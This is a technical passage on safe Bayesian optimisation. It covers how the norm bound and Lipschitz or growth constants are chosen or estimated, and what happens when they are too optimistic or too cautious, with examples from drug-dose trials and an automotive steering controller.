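*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* gives a way to choose $B$ without guessing it directly. In each round, the algorithm generates many random functions that fit the readings so far, up to noise, and vary freely elsewhere. It computes their norms and takes one of the largest as its estimate of $B$. It also uses a neural network's prediction of the norm as a heuristic minimum for the estimate.

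The number of random functions, $m$, must satisfy

$$(1-\gamma)^{m-1}\big(1+\gamma(m-1)\big) \le \kappa,$$

where $\gamma$ is the accepted chance that the estimate is too low and $1-\kappa$ is the confidence in that statement. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\kappa=0.01$, the algorithm needs 64 functions. It can then discard the largest norm and use the second largest, unless the network's prediction is higher. If the intervals themselves hold with probability 0.99, the whole search is safe with probability at least $0.9\times0.99$, or about 89%, again with 99% confidence.

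This guarantee assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The user sets that distribution by choosing how many bumps each random function has and how tall they can be. In one illustration, the researchers used 500 bumps with coefficients between −1 and 1. If the real function has sharper features than these choices tend to produce, the estimate can be too low. The choices replace a direct guess of $B$ but can be just as hard to justify.

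### Wrong growth bounds in M-SafeOpt

Losalka and Scarlett tested M-SafeOpt with both growth bounds wrong at once. They multiplied the true $L_f$ by $c$ and divided the true $L'_g$ by $c$, with $c$ equal to 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5. This multiplies the ratio $L_f/L'_g$ that the algorithm uses by $c^2$, so it is 25 times too high when $c=5$ and 100 times too low when $c=0.1$. They ran the test on the Branin-type problem and on the simulated two-drug trial, where the goal was either the single best action or the best dose at every $x$.

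When $c$ was above 1, the bounds were valid but too cautious, and average regret fell more slowly. In the two-companion example, suppose companion B guarantees a benefit of 0.6, and the upper confidence bound for benefit at companion A's boundary dose is 0.45. With the correct ratio of 4, the algorithm can stop raising the dose with A once it has established that toxicity at the boundary is within 0.0375 of the limit, because $0.45 + 4\times0.0375 = 0.6$. With $c=2$ the ratio is 16, and the margin has to be below about 0.0094, which takes more trials to establish.

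If the readings are noisy, narrowing an interval to a quarter of its width takes about 16 times as many readings. In general, the number grows like $c^4$, so $c=5$ would take about 625 times as many. Losalka and Scarlett's tests used noise-free readings on both problems, so cautious values would probably add more readings in a real trial than they did in those tests.

Values of $c$ below 1 made average regret fall faster because the algorithm dropped poor values of $x$ sooner and spent less time at the boundary. Losalka and Scarlett warn that it could also have dropped the best $x$, and they attribute its success to the well-behaved test functions. In the two-drug trial, the best dose is also well inside the safe range. Once the search has certified that dose, valid confidence bounds prevent it from dropping the corresponding $x$, whatever growth bounds it uses, so an optimistic value can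 do damage only before then.

The danger is greater when the best dose lies beyond the certified boundary. In the earlier version of the two-companion example, setting $L_f$ to 0.5 instead of 2 made the algorithm calculate A's highest possible benefit as 0.5. It therefore dropped A in favour of B, which had a benefit of 0.6, and missed a dose of A with a benefit of 0.8.

Such an exclusion is permanent in the original version of M-SafeOpt, but Losalka and Scarlett's implementation tests every $x$ again in each round. If later readings lower B's guaranteed benefit to 0.45, A's possible benefit of 0.5 exceeds it and A returns to the search.

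This change helps when an early confidence bound was misleading, for instance because the fitted kernel was poor, but it may not help when the growth bounds are wrong. If B's guarantee stays at 0.6 and the readings of A don't change, the algorithm repeats its calculation and excludes A again. Recovering from that error requires more cautious growth bounds, such as those in the adaptive schedule described earlier.

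### Finding a Lipschitz constant for a car

Stenger and colleagues say that finding an upper bound on $L$ "is not trivial" in practice. They suggest using a simulation or a sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly the outcome responds to each setting. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* also recommends using physical knowledge of the system.

The most detailed application is the steering controller in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*. The researchers scaled every controller parameter to between 0 and 1. The table gives their values of $L$. They chose the values for the simulations using a grid of settings and expert knowledge, and the values for the real car using expert knowledge and the simulations.

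| Constraint | Limit | $L$ in simulation | $L$ on the car, one parameter | $L$ on the car, three parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the planned path | 2 m | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Turning rate after a disturbance | 0.2 rad/s | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

These numbers determine the step length. Suppose the car strays at most 0.5 m from its path during a lap, and the noise allowance is 0.1 m, as in the simulations. The remaining margin is 1.4 m. With $L=4$, this constraint allows the parameter to change by 0.35, about a third of its range. With $L=10$, it allows a change of only 0.14. A larger constant makes sense when several parameters can change together. If the distance from the path could change by up to 4 m per unit of each of three parameters, the combined Lipschitz constant could be as high as $4\sqrt3$, or about 6.9.

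In simulation, the researchers ran each version of the algorithm 100 times with one, two and three parameters. Neither SafeOpt-MC nor MCLoSBO, the version of LoSBO for several constraints, broke a limit. The standard version of MCLoSBO found controllers about as good as SafeOpt-MC's. MCLoSBO's final controllers varied more in quality when the kernel was fitted during the run.

Stopping the car after every lap was impractical, so the researchers also developed a version that chooses the next setting while the current lap is still running. It certifies settings using only completed laps. With two or three parameters, this version found better controllers in simulation than the standard one.

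The real car completed 28 laps without a violation, which is encouraging but limited evidence about the constants. If each lap had an independent 10% chance of a violation, 28 clean laps would happen about 5% of the time. For the turning rate, the researchers also used a less cautious constant on the car than in simulation, so the safety of those laps depended on their judgement that the real car was not much more sensitive.

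Checking $L$ on a grid gets harder as the number of parameters grows. Fiedler and colleagues tested LoS-GP-UCB, the version of LoSBO that searches without a grid, on functions of two, six and ten variables, but they still computed $L$ by evaluating the known function on a fine grid. With only ten points per variable, a grid in ten dimensions has ten billion points, far too many to measure on a real machine. On functions of one variable, LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO and better than Real-β-SafeOpt.

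### Which mistakes can more trials repair?

Errors in the two directions have very different consequences:

| Constant | Too optimistic | Too cautious |
|---|---|---|
| $B$ for toxicity, or the multiplier $\beta$ | Unsafe trials | More readings per step, and a short search may never start |
| Kernel length scale | Too long: unsafe trials | Too short: slower search |
| $L$ in SafeOpt and LoSBO | Unsafe trials | Shorter steps, and a search on a grid may stop for good |
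| Noise bound $E$ in LoSBO | Unsafe trials | Shorter steps, and a search on a grid may stop for good |
| $L_f$ and $L'_g$ in M-SafeOpt | A better action missed | More trials near the safe boundary |

The first four rows assume that the constant helps to certify actions, which $\beta$ and the kernel don't do in LoSBO.

In SafeOpt, more readings can make up for a cautious $B$, because they keep narrowing the interval at the seed. They can't make up for a cautious $L$ on a grid, because the longest permitted step may be shorter than the grid spacing even when $g$ is known exactly.

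When an algorithm certifies each action by its own confidence bounds, without using $L$, a cautiously large $B$ can also stop it permanently. In the earlier example with exact readings at doses 0 and 0.05, the allowance for uncertainty at dose 0.1 was 0.17 with $B=2$. With $B=10$ it is 0.84, and repeating those readings doesn't reduce it.

A user who sees the search stay at its seed can suspect that a constant is too cautious, but may not notice an optimistic constant until the search breaks the limit. Starting with a high $L$ or $B$ and lowering it until the search begins to move gives up the guarantee, because the first value that allows movement may already be too low. Fiedler and colleagues stress that a hard safety limit rules out a tuning phase, since the limit applies from the first trial.
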